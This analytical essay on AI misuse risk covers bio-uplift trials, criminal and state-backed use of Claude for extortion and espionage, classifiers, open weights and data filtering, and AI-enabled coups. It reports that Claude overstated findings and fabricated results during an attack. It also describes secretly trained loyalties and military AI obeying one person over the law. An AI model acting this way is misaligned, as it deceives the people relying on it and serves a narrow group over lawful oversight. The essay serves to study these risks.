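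Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial comparing how much Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped beginners write a plan. The company ran the trial before releasing Beam in November. It acknowledged that the trial had too few people for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work.

Comparing a new model with those already available is a sensible way to measure the effect of one release, but it can miss a gradual rise. If each new model is 20% more helpful than the last, no single release looks alarming, but after five such increases the newest model is about 2.5 times as helpful as the first.

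Even a large measured uplift might not increase attacks proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. They presumably assumed that laboratory accidents would continue regardless and that many would-be attackers would still fail at something else.

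Beginners are only one of the groups that matter. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that organised groups can do more with the same information because their members pool skills and equipment. Insiders such as Ivins get past safeguards on a model because they already have access. States gain relatively less because they start with so much, but a small improvement to a large programme may do more damage than a large improvement to a hopeless one.

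### One criminal and one state

Computer crime needs no laboratory, so AI has already changed it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used Claude to break into at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and had threatened to publish their data unless they paid. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Extortion of this kind used to take a team with several specialities.

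In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for a handful of decisions. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, so the attackers had to check its results.

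AI let the criminal run a campaign alone, while the state could presumably have done its spying without AI by using more staff. That fits the idea that small actors gain more in absolute capability. But both accounts come from the company whose product the attackers used, and a company can report only the misuse it detects on its own systems. Such reports miss anyone who runs an open-weight model at home.

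### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

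Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK reported no mass attacks. This went fairly well for the defenders, who had the advantage of looking first, but it was close. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, and AI can help them exploit it faster. Millions of site owners also have to install the fix before it protects them, even though the maintainers only need to write it once.

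Biology favours the attacker more. Amodei points out that a disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccines and treatment have to reach very large numbers of people quickly. Better vaccines and air purification would help, as would requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders, which he supports. He expects prevention to remain the main defence until technology shifts the balance.

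### Restricting access

A company can refuse requests, close accounts, and run a second program, called a classifier, that blocks dangerous answers. Amodei reports that classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. He worries that competitors will drop theirs to save money, since the company that pays for a safeguard gets only a small part of the benefit. Such safeguards also don't block everything. In Zhang and Knight's study, which used models from 2025, 89.6% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information.

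These controls don't work on open-weight models, and the best of those are only some months behind the leading models, so restricting only the leading companies delays misuse by months. That delay helps if defenders use it, for example to fix software before attackers get an equally good model.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tried to keep hacking skills out of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Users can't switch off this safeguard as they can a refusal, though they could try to train the skills back in.

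The previous model had scored 33%, so filtering undid only about a sixth of the improvement. A model that is very good at programming can probably work out much of hacking for itself. Filtering might do more in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised and a model can't test its guesses by running them on a computer.

### The few who control the strongest systems

Bostrom thought the surest protection if a black ball turned up would be policing good enough to stop nearly every attacker in advance. He imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones while officials watched for suspicious behaviour, and he knew how dangerous this would be in the wrong hands. Measures against small actors tend to give power to whoever enforces them, and a few people with the strongest AI could do more harm than any lone attacker.

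*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom refuse. If AI can do those people's work, a leader no longer has to persuade them. The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state might deploy military AI that obeys one person instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might train a secret loyalty into models that governments later depend on. Or a small group might keep the best models to itself and use them to plan and hack while nobody else has anything comparable.

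Seizing power is a contest, so relative capability is decisive. An independent hacker with last year's model is no match for the owner of this year's. The evidence on the laboratories' lead therefore applies directly to this danger, though it matters little for a crime that anybody can copy.

Amodei worries more about misuse of AI by governments and AI companies than about misuse by individuals. The Chinese Communist Party concerns him most, followed by democracies with strong AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to include the last group. His proposals include keeping advanced chips from China and forbidding democratic governments to use AI for mass surveillance of their own citizens. His company competes with Chinese ones, which is a reason to examine the chip proposal closely, but not to dismiss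 it.

An attempt to seize power with AI could be likely even if few actors were capable of one. Suppose ten people or organisations could try, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one tries within ten years is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, the same as for a million people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a single year. The 1% is invented, but ambition for power is much more common among leaders than a wish to start a plague is among the public. The leaders' choices would not be independent either, because one leader's attempt, or the fear of one, could provoke the others.

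This argument has less direct evidence than the one about small actors. Criminals already use AI for extortion, but nobody has yet used it to replace the people a coup requires. An AI system might also refuse an illegal order, as some officers do, but only if its developers train it to and outsiders can check that they have.

Restricting strong models to a few people or organisations hinders lone attackers but helps would-be dictators, and releasing everything has the opposite effect. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest sharing powerful capabilities among several trusted organisations and parts of government, so that no group has sole access, without releasing them to everyone. Companies can also withhold specific capabilities. Moonshot tried to withhold a dangerous one while publishing nearly everything else its model could do, though the 81% score suggests that much of the dangerous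 capability remained.
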